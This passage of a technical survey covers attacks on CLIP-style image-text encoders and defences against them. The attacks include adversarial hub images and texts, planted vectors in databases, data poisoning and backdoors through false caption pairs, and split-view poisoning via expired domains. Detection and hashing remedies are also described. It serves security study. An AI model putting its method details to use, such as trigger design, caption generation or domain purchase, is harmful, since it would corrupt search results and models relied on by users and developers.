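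With the defence, universal hubs almost never ranked first. The defence also corrected some natural hubs, so the right photograph ranked first for 49.7% of queries, compared with 48.4% before the attack.

The defence barely affected hubs built for a single cluster. Few queries in a general bank concern any one topic, so the hub's similarities to the stored queries are low and it looks like a genuine photograph of that topic. The defence also made these hubs harder to notice, because it removed nearly all their top rankings in unrelated searches. A bank with many queries on every topic might detect more of them, but it would have to be very large.

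The defence also takes a lot of computation to maintain, because the operator must recompute the stored similarities whenever someone adds an image. If the operator does this only once a day, the defence does not affect new hubs until the next update. With a variant that is over 100 times faster, universal hubs ranked first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%. The attackers did not know about the defence in any of these tests, so an attack adapted to it would probably do better.

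Researchers have proposed many other corrections for natural hubs. *MINER* (2026) recommends one called CSLS, which subtracts from each score the average similarity of both the query and the item to their nearest neighbours. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) still describes hubness as largely unaddressed in searches across text and images.

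Altering every image before encoding it, for instance with JPEG compression or blurring, is a weaker defence. When the team included these alterations in the attack, the resulting hubs still ranked first for 24.6% of queries.

### Scanning a collection for hubs

An operator can also search the collection for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner from Cisco for finding them.

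1. Run 10,000 sample queries and record which items appear in the top 20, giving more weight to higher places.
2. Compare each item's total with the median, so that a few extreme hubs can't distort the standard of comparison.
3. Sort the queries into clusters and measure how evenly an item's appearances spread across them. A universal hub appears in nearly all clusters, an ordinary item in a few.
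4. Add small random changes to the queries and check whether the item still appears.
5. Combine the results into one score and pass the highest-scoring items to a person.

The test collections of food and MSCOCO images each had about 5,000 items, including ten planted hubs. The ten highest-scoring items contained nine of the hubs, and the top 20 contained all ten. (The paper also claims that a review of the top 0.1% finds every hub, but that is only six items.)

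Hubs for a single topic were again a problem. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them in a collection that also had 15 harmless universal hubs, and none of the ten appeared on the list. The scanner found all ten when it used only queries about the right topic, but an operator doesn't know in advance which topic an attacker has chosen and would have to scan each one. With ten alerts for each of the 40 topics in the MSCOCO test, that could mean checking 400 items in a collection of 5,000.

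The planted hubs were also easier to find than real ones would be. Habler and colleagues optimised vectors directly, without making an image for each, so they could place the vectors exactly at the centre of their target queries. A perturbed image's vector gets only part of the way there, so it should stand out less. They also did not test attackers who know about the scanner. Such an attacker could lower a hub's scanner score by letting it appear in fewer search results.

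To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on a million ordinary text passages. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the other tests scored between 13 and 17. The margin is encouraging, but the two sets of scores come from different collections.

### Planted vectors in a database

An attacker who can write to a search system's vector database can insert vectors directly, without an image. In their Black-Hole Attack, Li and colleagues sorted the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters, placed new vectors at the centre of each and attached harmful text to them. An attacker without write access could publish a ready-made dataset containing such vectors and wait for somebody to load it.

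Their main tests used text queries and text documents. Planted vectors making up 1% of the database took between 30% and 81% of the top-ten places, depending on the dataset, the encoder and the search index. When all the planted vectors were placed around one overall centre, they took only about 30%. Text-to-text and image-to-image search have no modality gap, so genuine items lie close to their queries, and vectors around a single centre can't outrank most of them.

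The attacker can also work without seeing the database, by encoding public collections of questions with the same encoder and placing vectors at the centres of the resulting embeddings. These vectors filled more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 datasets, and on several datasets this attack beat the one with full access. The other four datasets had documents that closely resembled the queries.

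Li and colleagues' largest test had 138 million documents, so planting vectors equal to 1% of the database would mean adding about 1.4 million entries. They describe the number of planted vectors as small, but an operator might notice an upload of that size. The single perturbed image in the MSCOCO test was 0.02% of its collection.

One of the two kinds of defence tested changes the vectors to reduce hubness. One such method left planted vectors in at least 65% of the top-ten places, and another made the search nearly useless. The best compromise subtracts the average vector from every vector and rescales the results. It cut the planted share to 2–12%, but lost 23–41% of the correct results.

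The second defence uses a sample of stored vectors as test queries and deletes any entry that appears unusually often in the results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, this cut the planted share from 77.0% to 7.1% when the attacker had used the database's own vectors to place the hubs. When the attacker had used public questions, the share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%. Stored documents and real questions lie in somewhat different regions, so test queries drawn from the documents missed hubs placed among the questions.

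The same problem is likely to be worse in image search. Images and texts are much further apart, so an operator who tests the collection with its own photographs would probably overlook a hub at the centre of the text queries. Scanning for hubs requires the kind of queries users submit.

Encoding all the documents again removes the planted vectors, because they don't match the text attached to them. This takes a lot of compute for a large database, but an operator could check a random sample of new entries with much less. This check wouldn't detect a perturbed image, because its vector does come from the image.

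### One text that fits most images

The attack also works in the other direction, using one text that lies close to most images. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) found such texts for ten CLIP models. They averaged the vectors of the 5,000 photographs in a tuning set. According to the formula above, this average gives the best possible position for a hub.

Finding a text for that position is harder than perturbing an image, because words can't change by small amounts. Deguchi and colleagues trained a language model to turn text vectors back into text, generated 4,096 candidates and kept the best. They then replaced one token at a time with the vocabulary token that raised the average similarity most, keeping several versions at each step. This took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors for the smallest OpenAI model tested. The search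 needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs.

The result for that model starts with "today color photo" and continues with about 20 fragments such as "dishstaged" and "garethapproached". During the search, the text's vector left the region of the text vectors and moved towards the middle of the image vectors.

This matters for CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a caption describes an image. It is defined as

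$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(f(x),g(y)),\,0\big)$$

for an image x and a caption y, and it requires no human caption for comparison. Deguchi and colleagues gave the same nonsense text to every photograph and compared its scores with those of captions written by people. The second set of photographs, nocaps, tests whether the text also works on images from another source.

| Encoder | Human captions, MSCOCO | Hub text, MSCOCO | Hub text beats human caption, MSCOCO | Hub text beats human caption, nocaps |
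|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7% | 49.5% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 35.4% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 41.1% |

The nonsensical hub text scored higher than the human caption for more than half of the photographs with all ten encoders on MSCOCO and with five on nocaps. Scores from Apple's encoder agree well with human judgements of captions, yet it gave the hub text the largest advantage of the ten on MSCOCO.

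A captioning program that printed this text under every MSCOCO photograph would therefore get a higher average CLIPScore than human writers. Researchers often use CLIPScore to measure differences smaller than this error. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, human captions scored 0.020 higher than those of BLIP-2, a captioning model, while the nonsense scored 0.083 higher than the human captions. Training a captioning model to raise its CLIPScore could also reward text of this kind.

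The hub text did less damage in searches for captions, where it has to outscore every caption in the collection, not just one. Adding one copy lowered the share of photographs whose top result was a correct caption from 50.5% to 44.2% on ViT-B/32, and from 70.4% to 41.1% on Apple's encoder. Adding an ordinary caption had no effect. With 1,000 copies of the hub text, the share of correct captions among Apple's top 1,000 results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%.

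The weakness also appears in SigLIP 2, which was released in 2025 and uses a different contrastive loss from CLIP's. On that model, a hub text averaged 0.406, compared with 0.381 for human captions, and cut correct first results from 69.4% to 54.2%.

Unlike a perturbed image, a hub text looks wrong to anyone who reads it. Deguchi and colleagues expect that a language model could filter out such texts, though a strict filter might also remove genuine texts with many technical terms or new words. They did not look for hub texts that read naturally, which would be harder to find and to filter. For benchmarks that already have human captions, comparing a text's wording with those captions, in addition to using CLIPScore, would catch nonsensical hub texts with little extra work.

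## A few false captions in millions of training pairs

The attacks described so far mislead a trained encoder. An attacker can also act earlier, by publishing pictures with false captions and waiting for somebody to collect them as training data. In experiments by Carlini and Terzis, three false pairs among 3 million made a model misread a chosen picture in 40% of attempts. With 300 false pairs, they planted a backdoor that worked 50% of the time.

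### Moving the picture instead of the caption

An attacker can give a fixed-label classifier a false label directly, but can give a contrastive model only a false caption. If a photograph of a dog is paired with a caption about basketball, training can bring their embeddings together by moving either one, but the attack works only if the photograph's embedding moves. If the text encoder instead learns to place that one caption near images of dogs, the photograph's embedding stays where it was and still doesn't match "a photo of a basketball".

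Carlini and Terzis get round this by giving the same picture many different captions about the target. They reason that moving one picture is simpler for the model than moving every caption, and the contrastive loss supports this. Let u be the picture's vector and $v_1,\dots,v_n$ the vectors of its n false captions. Apart from a constant factor, the part of the loss that pulls these pairs together is

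$$\ell=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\cdot v_i$$

and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u}=-\frac{n}{\tau}\,\bar v,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,u$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the captions' vectors. Training pulls the picture n times towards that average, but pulls each caption only once towards the picture. If the attacker used the same caption n times, it would also receive n pulls, and nothing would favour moving the picture.

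Genuine pairs probably add to the imbalance. True captions of basketball pictures use the same words as the false captions, which discourages the text encoder from moving their embeddings far, but no genuine pair contains the attacker's photograph. Varied captions also help the attacker because their average embedding lies in the middle of the sentences about basketball, so it should be close to whatever description a later user writes.

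### Writing the captions

The simplest way to build a caption set is to search a public training collection for captions that contain the target word. Some results are unsuitable, such as a caption about a hoop without a net beside a country house, but most describe the target. The attacker can also use the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, which brings the picture close to the sentences a later classifier is likely to use.

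Researchers still use both methods to test defences. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) search for captions by keyword for targeted poisoning and suggest templates for backdoors. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) also gives the 80 templates as a source of false captions.

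A filter that removes exact duplicates might catch a picture that appears many times, but an attacker can evade it by adding faint random noise to each copy or changing a few words in the captions. Carlini and Terzis report that these changes don't weaken the attack.

### Three pairs in 3 million

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, on two collections of captioned pictures from the internet. Conceptual Captions has 3 million pairs, and the part of YFCC they used has 15 million. Training one model took about 100 GPU hours on the smaller collection and 600 on the larger.

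For each test, the researchers chose a random picture and a random ImageNet category as the target, then added between 1 and 512 false pairs to the training data. The success rate is the share of 32 trained models that assigned the picture to the target category. A random guess among the 1,000 categories would succeed 0.1% of the time.

Adding three false pairs to Conceptual Captions gave a success rate of 40% in zero-shot classification, and adding 15 to YFCC gave 20%. In both cases, the attack added one false pair per million. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled pictures with many unlabelled ones, had to poison 0.1% of the data, a share 1,000 times larger. The difference between the 40% and 20% rates could be due to chance, because with only 32 models, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

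The attack also worked on linear probes, simple classifiers trained on image vectors. Carlini and Terzis trained the probes on 50,000 ImageNet pictures after the poisoning, and they were vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was. A linear probe never uses the text encoder, so the false captions must have moved the picture's vector, as the attacker intended. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary pictures, so an owner who only checked accuracy would not notice the attack.

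### A trigger that brings unrelated pictures together

For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a 16×16-pixel checkerboard in the top left corner of many different images, covering about 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image. They used a keyword search to find the captions about the target.

One poisoned model can hold several targeted attacks but, in this design, only one backdoor. The team therefore trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, using about 10,000 GPU hours. With 300 false pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the dataset, the success rate in zero-shot classification was 50%.

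Later attacks have done better. Huang and colleagues describe success as almost perfect when the same share of the data is poisoned, and say that attacks on supervised models generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data. Their use of template captions may explain part of the improvement, because templates match the sentences used in zero-shot classification more closely than web captions do.

Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor sometimes worked in zero-shot classification but failed on a linear probe of the same model. Carlini and Terzis do not explain this result, but it means a test with one kind of classifier can miss a backdoor that affects another.

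**Measuring the backdoor by similarity.** Success rates are expensive to measure because each model gives only one yes or no. Carlini and Terzis therefore compared pictures with each other. In a model with 0.01% poisoned data, two ordinary pictures had a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, and two pictures with the trigger had 0.78. In angles, the trigger brings unrelated pictures from about 84 degrees apart to 39. The team expressed the change as a score,

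$$z=\frac{\bar s_{\text{trigger}}-\bar s_{\text{ordinary}}}{\sigma_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity between two pictures and σ is the standard deviation for ordinary pictures. Here z is about 5. (The published definition divides by the variance, but that would give about 37, and the reported scores fit the standard deviation.)

The score varies less between models than the success rate does, so eight models per setting were enough. It is also relevant to classification, because the probability that two pictures get the same label rises steeply with their similarity. However, the score doesn't show which label they get. Pictures with the trigger could cluster away from the attacker's target and still score highly, so a high z is good evidence of a backdoor but not proof that it produces the target label.

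With 75 false pairs, a trigger of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, one of 4 by 4 began to work, and one of 16 by 16 worked significantly better. Larger triggers were not clearly better than that.

The best position for the trigger depended on the number of false pairs. With 75 pairs, a trigger that was always in the same corner gave a z of 2.5, while one placed at random gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked much better, and a trigger anywhere in the picture then activated the backdoor. An attacker therefore needs more false pairs if they can't control where the trigger will appear, for example when it is on an object in front of a camera.

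### Does the number or the share matter?

Training on more data dilutes any false pairs in it. To test whether this weakens the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of false pairs fixed and varied the training collection from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 false pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, although their share of the data fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it remained strong up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million.

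They suggest that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as there are enough false pairs. The figures also fit a threshold based on the false pairs' share of the data. The 75 pairs still worked at 0.0075% of the data and had weakened at 0.00375%, while the 300 pairs never made up less than 0.01%. If the threshold lies between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, 300 pairs would start to lose their effect between 4 and 8 million training pairs, just beyond the range of the experiment.

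The difference is large for a collection the size of CLIP's, which has 400 million pairs. The table extends the Conceptual Captions results under each assumption.

| Attack | False pairs in 3 million | Needed in 400 million if only the number matters | Needed in 400 million if only the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen picture, 40% success | 3 | 3 | 400 |
| Backdoor, 50% success | 300 | 300 | 40,000 |

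Publishing 300 pictures one by one is feasible, but publishing 40,000 is a lot of work. An attacker may be able to reach even 40,000 by buying expired web domains whose pictures a collection still links to.

Other experiments haven't settled whether an attack's success depends on the share of false pairs or their number. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) kept the share at 0.24% while reducing the data to a half and a quarter of its size, and found no relation between the size of the data and the strength of the attack. This suggests that the share matters, but even the smallest collection contained about 350 false pairs, which may have been more than the attack needed. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also kept the share fixed, but found that success rose quickly as the data grew and then levelled off, as one would expect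 if an attack needs a minimum number of false pairs.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of parameters had a clearer effect in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. They never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. Models with 5 million gave erratic results, with one z of 5.4 and another of 0.3, while every model with 30 million scored between 5.1 and 5.9. A larger model can probably memorise a rare pattern without giving up anything else it has to learn. The same capacity makes it more accurate, so a developer who chose a smaller model to avoid the problem would lose quality.

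### Confusing whole classes

Yang and colleagues made searches for sheep return aeroplanes by pairing captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes in the training data. They took OpenAI's pretrained ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and trained it for 10 more rounds on poisoned data. They added 125 false pairs (0.08%) to two combined photograph collections, Flickr30k and PASCAL. In MSCOCO, they paired captions about boats with pictures of dogs, using 1,420 false pairs (0.24%).

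They tested the models on captions and pictures that were not in the training data, so the models had to connect the two classes rather than remember particular pairs. They also repeated the attack while keeping one encoder unchanged, to find out which encoder learns the false connection. The table gives the percentage of test captions for which a picture from the target class ranked first or in the top ten, and the average rank of the best such picture.

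| Encoders trained on poisoned data | Flickr-PASCAL: first | Top ten | Average best rank | MSCOCO: first | Top ten | Average best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 3.2 | 47.9 | 0.4 | 14.0 | 126.7 |
| Image encoder only | 20.0 | 92.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 46.0 | 17.6 |
| Text encoder only | 25.6 | 91.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 50.0 | 23.2 |
| Both | 28.0 | 93.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 51.6 | 15.3 |

Either encoder can learn most of the false connection on its own, which supports the concern that the captions' embeddings might move instead of the pictures'. This makes little difference in a search engine, because the query and the wrong picture end up close together either way. It matters more to an attacker whose victim will use only the image encoder, for instance in a linear probe.

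Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoning the image encoder improves the target's average rank more, while poisoning the text encoder puts the target first more often. Most of these differences are small, particularly in how often the target ranks first on MSCOCO. When the team trained both encoders, the image vectors changed more than the text vectors.

The attack also worked for most other pairs of classes. The team tried all combinations of PASCAL's 20 classes, and in most cases the best target picture ranked about tenth on average. Searches were hardest to redirect towards pictures of people. Many pictures with other labels, such as "chair", also show people, and the team thinks these extra genuine examples weaken the effect of the false ones.

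An attacker can redirect several searches at once, though not always equally well. When the training data contained false pairs for two goals, aeroplanes appeared in the top ten for 97.6% of the sheep captions, but birds appeared for only 55.2% of the sofa captions. An attack that directed all the sheep captions to a single aeroplane picture put that picture in the top ten for 96.8% of them. The picture then resembles a hub for one topic, except that the attacker has changed the encoder instead of the picture.

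The attacker doesn't need to poison the collection that people will search. When the false pairs were in Visual Genome, a separate set of captioned pictures, aeroplanes still reached the top ten for 96.0% of the sheep captions in Flickr-PASCAL. The sheep attack hardly affected ordinary searches. The poisoned Flickr-PASCAL model found the right picture in the top ten for 96.8% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a clean model.

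### Attacks through captions alone

The attack by Yao and colleagues changes only the captions. Captions found by keyword often describe much besides the target, which can pull the picture's embedding in the wrong direction. Suitable captions can also be scarce. In a sample of 1 million captions, more than half of ImageNet's categories had too few for an attack that uses 30 captions per picture.

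The method selects good captions and writes more of them, using a public CLIP model that differs from the one under attack.

1. Collect captions that mention the target, together with their pictures.
2. Remove a few words from each caption, choosing them so that the remaining text still matches its picture but no longer resembles the name of the target. What remains is the background.
3. Rank the captions by how close their backgrounds are to the target. For a boat, a caption that mentions a harbour would probably rank above one that mentions a car park.
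4. Shift the vectors of the best captions slightly towards their pictures, turn the results back into sentences with a text generator, and keep the sentences that differ most from each other.

Yao and colleagues tested this on CLIP models with a ResNet-50, each trained on 1 million pairs. For targeted poisoning, they used 24 pictures with 35 false captions each and compared the method with that of Yang and colleagues.

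They also planted triggers in text, using either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." They added the trigger to captions that weren't about boats and paired these captions with pictures of boats, so that any query containing the trigger would return boats. For comparison, they used randomly chosen captions with the same trigger. The figures show the percentage of pictures misread as the target or, for text triggers, the percentage of queries with the trigger whose first result was a boat.

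| Attack | Conceptual Captions: simpler captions | Conceptual Captions: ToxicTextCLIP | YFCC: simpler captions | YFCC: ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen picture | 62.5 | 95.8 | 66.7 | 91.7 |
| Trigger word | 72.1 | 92.7 | 50.5 | 70.6 |
| Trigger sentence | 64.4 | 98.7 | 67.0 | 79.1 |

The top row shows that the new captions fooled the model on 23 of 24 pictures in Conceptual Captions, compared with 15 before. Selecting captions alone or rewriting them alone raised this to 20 or 21. Three defences, including the retraining method CleanCLIP, lowered the new attack's success only to between 64% and 75%.

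The attack lowered zero-shot accuracy slightly, from 33.4% to 32.2% on Conceptual Captions and from 11.0% to 9.0% on YFCC. The YFCC drop is almost a fifth of a weak model's accuracy, so an owner with a clean model for comparison might notice it.

Text triggers needed few false pairs. The attack with the trigger word "zx" used 20 pictures of boats with five captions each, or 0.01% of the data. But someone has to put the trigger into a query, and hardly anybody except the attacker would type "zx". The trigger sentence is more worrying, because an ordinary user might type it, or a program might add something like it to every query.

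Better captions can also strengthen a backdoor whose trigger is in the picture. In another test, they raised the share of searches that ranked the target first from 79.3% to 85.7%.

### From small models to deployed ones

The size experiment covered models with 1 to 30 million parameters, while Xie's OpenEmbed encoders have up to 9 billion. Larger models were easier to backdoor within that range, and if that trend continues, current encoders are more vulnerable than the models tested. The effect of more data is even less certain, because the experiments stop at 15 million pairs for targeted poisoning and 3 million for backdoors.

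The training procedure also differed from that of large models. Carlini and Terzis went through the data 30 times, so a model that misread a picture because of three false pairs had been trained on each of them 30 times. A developer with a much larger collection may go through it fewer times, which would give the model fewer chances to memorise a rare pair. Carlini and Terzis also used batches of 1,024 pairs, compared with CLIP's 32,768, and none of these studies tested how batch size affects the attack.

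The study by Yang and colleagues may be the closest to how companies now build encoders such as Gemini Embedding 2, which start from an existing model and then learn to match texts and images. In their tests, the false pairs had a strong effect after one or two rounds of additional training. However, they used a CLIP model from 2021 and trained it further on well under a million pairs.

Developers can also remove false pairs before training. The filter in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples across 19 versions of such attacks, although some attacks designed to evade it succeeded. The filter looks for patterns that recur across examples, so it may miss an attack that uses only three false pairs.

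## Getting false pairs into a scraped dataset, and finding them

An attacker who publishes pictures with false captions can't be sure that anyone will collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe the more reliable method of replacing pictures in existing datasets. They estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in widely used datasets for less than $60 a year.

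### Datasets made of addresses

Most large image-text datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. The non-profit LAION, for example, publishes lists of web addresses, each with a caption. To train a model on a list, users run a program that downloads the image from each address. Maintainers leave out the images partly for copyright and privacy reasons and partly because of size, since the images in LAION's largest dataset would fill several hundred terabytes.

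The caption stays the same after publication, but the picture is whatever the address returns on the day of the download. Website owners only lease their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can take over the lease. The new leaseholder can then return any picture from the old addresses, and every later downloader will pair it with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader receive different content from the same address. It doesn't affect people who downloaded the images before the lease was taken over.

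### How much an attacker could buy

To measure the risk, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if it had no record in any of four lookups, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. The last two columns give minimum values.

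| Dataset | Released | Pairs, millions | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

In LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 images. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already for sale at this price, because collecting the list had taken almost a year.

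Enough domains to control 0.01% of a dataset's images cost $60 a year at July 2023 prices. That doesn't include the cost of running a server, and the attacker has to keep paying until the victim downloads the data. The $60 may not be enough to plant a backdoor like Carlini and Terzis's, which used 300 false pairs in 3 million, though *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) could suggest that it is by mentioning the price directly below that result. Carlini and Terzis wrote their own captions, whereas someone who buys a domain has to use the captions already in the dataset's list, and the cheapest domains may have none that mention the target.

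### A test with the captions left as they were

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack could work with unchanged captions. They chose ten ImageNet categories, such as "apple", whose names each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 LAION-400M images on domains that could be bought. The domains for all ten categories cost at most $1,000 in total. For each category, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained its name with one unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. This paired each picture with many different captions about its target category, as in the attack by Carlini and Terzis.

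They poisoned ten more pictures in the same way, using captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to reject harmless pictures. That filter compares an image's vector with those of a list of unsafe concepts.

The team trained one CLIP model on the altered data. It misclassified six of the first ten pictures as the attacker wanted, and the safety filter rejected nine of the other ten. The false pairs for each picture made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. These success rates are rough because they come from one model and ten pictures per goal, but the dataset was as large as the one OpenAI used for CLIP. The results don't show whether the number of false pairs or their share of the dataset matters more, because the team did not try fewer than 1,000 per picture. The team also did not test a backdoor.

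### Had anyone already done it?

The team also bought six expired domains from each dataset, recorded requests for the missing images, and returned only error messages. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for those images. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

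They then looked for domains that had changed both owner and pictures since a dataset's release. For every domain with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, they compared new downloads with the original files. One domain had changed both, but its new owner was a domain trader who served an advertisement in place of every picture.

The team found no such domain in LAION-400M, but this search was less thorough. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed enough that the cosine similarity between their old and new CLIP vectors was below 0.99. The team could examine only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images. Both searches could have missed an attack on a few images, and neither covers the years since the method became public.

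### Why hash checks discard harmless pictures

The remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is to store a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same string. If x is the original file, x′ the downloaded one and H the hash function, the downloader keeps the picture only if

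$$H(x')=H(x)$$

This blocks any replacement made after the maintainer computed the hash. But the hash depends on every byte of the file, so the downloader also discards pictures that a website has only shrunk or saved in another format.

In a 2023 download of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images, although researchers had found no attack in this dataset.

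Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits because similar pictures get similar hashes. The COYO-700M dataset includes these hashes, but an attacker can alter a false picture until its hash matches the original's. Joint encoders have the same problem, since any measure that ignores small changes gives an attacker some freedom to exploit them.

A hash also can't show that the original picture matched its caption. A false pair would pass the hash check if an attacker published it before the maintainer collected it, or replaced the picture before anyone computed the hash. The second case is a concern for LAION-400M, because nobody kept its original image files and its hashes presumably come from a later download.

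### What maintainers changed

After the team contacted them, maintainers added SHA-256 hashes to six datasets: two versions of Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. That check is optional, and LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too because many users care more about accuracy than security. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

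LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because the Stanford Internet Observatory had found links to images of child abuse in it. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, which is still a list of links with text. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, and that each entry contains a hash of the image file as well as its address. An earlier release of LAION-5B had hashes of only the address and caption, which can't be used to detect that somebody has replaced the image.

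The English part of the research-safe version has 2.1 billion entries. LAION distributes it through Hugging Face as 467 gigabytes of files, and users must share their contact details to get access. This lets LAION know who has the list but doesn't affect what the addresses return. The addresses come from the original LAION-5B, so more of their domains have probably expired since the 2022 measurements.

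Some developers use a ready-made copy of the images instead of downloading them from the original addresses. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that such copies come from other people who rebuilt the dataset from the list. A copy protects its users from later changes at those addresses, but it also preserves any false picture that an address returned when somebody made the copy.

### Backdoored pictures have distant neighbours

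A developer who already has the pictures can look for poisoned pairs among them. Huang and colleagues found that the vectors of backdoored pictures are unusually far from their nearest neighbours.

Carlini and Terzis measured how the trigger draws unrelated pictures together in the embedding space. This moves them away from ordinary pictures of the same subjects. If 0.01% of the pairs carry the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains one such picture on average. Its nearest neighbours in the sample are then ordinary pictures some distance away, whereas an ordinary picture of a dog has many other dog pictures nearby.

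The simplest score is $d_k(x)$, the distance from picture x to its k-th nearest neighbour. It has the drawback that harmless pictures of rare subjects also have distant neighbours. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), therefore compares x with its own k neighbours, the set $N_k(x)$:

$$\text{SLOF}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

An ordinary picture scores about 1, even in a sparse region, because its neighbours are about as isolated as it is. A backdoored picture scores higher because its neighbours belong to denser groups.

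The third score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each fraction to the power m(o), the estimated number of dimensions in which the data vary around neighbour o. Where the data vary in many dimensions, distances tend to be similar, so a small difference is more significant. If m(o) is 10, a fraction equal to 1.1 becomes 2.6 and one equal to 1.5 becomes 58.

The scores depend on backdoored pictures being rare. An attacker could add enough backdoored pictures that each has others nearby even in a small sample, but that would require getting far more false pairs into the dataset.

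### Accuracy and running time

Huang and colleagues report that these scores detect backdoored pairs easily, while earlier detection methods fail. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Detection was weaker for models with a Vision Transformer as the image encoder than for those with a ResNet. It was also weaker for clean-label attacks, in which the captions match the pictures.

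Even a high AUC leaves many false alarms when poisoned pairs are so rare. With an AUC of 0.99, on average, 1% of clean pairs score higher than a given poisoned pair. In a dataset of 3 million pairs with 300 poisoned ones, that is about 30,000 clean pairs. A developer can reasonably delete the highest-scoring few per cent without checking them, but can't treat a high score as proof of an attack.

Scanning Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU hour. But the scores use vectors from a model that has already learned the backdoor, so the developer first has to train one on the suspect data. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU hours to train a model on the same dataset. The developer then has to train another model on the cleaned data, so the method roughly doubles the computation needed for training unless a smaller first model is good enough.

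### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any false pairs. The suspicious entries included 798 images with a caption about a birthday cake, about 0.02% of the dataset and more than twice the share that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor. Huang's team concluded that this was an unintended backdoor and that a popular OpenCLIP model had learned it.

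A model can therefore learn a backdoor even if no one has poisoned its training data, and anyone who discovered the visual pattern that activates it could use it.

The detector also flagged pairs whose original picture had disappeared. Huang reports in *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples* that some websites return a placeholder image from the old address, which the dataset then pairs with the original caption. This is split-view poisoning without an attacker, so a scan for backdoors can also remove ordinary errors.

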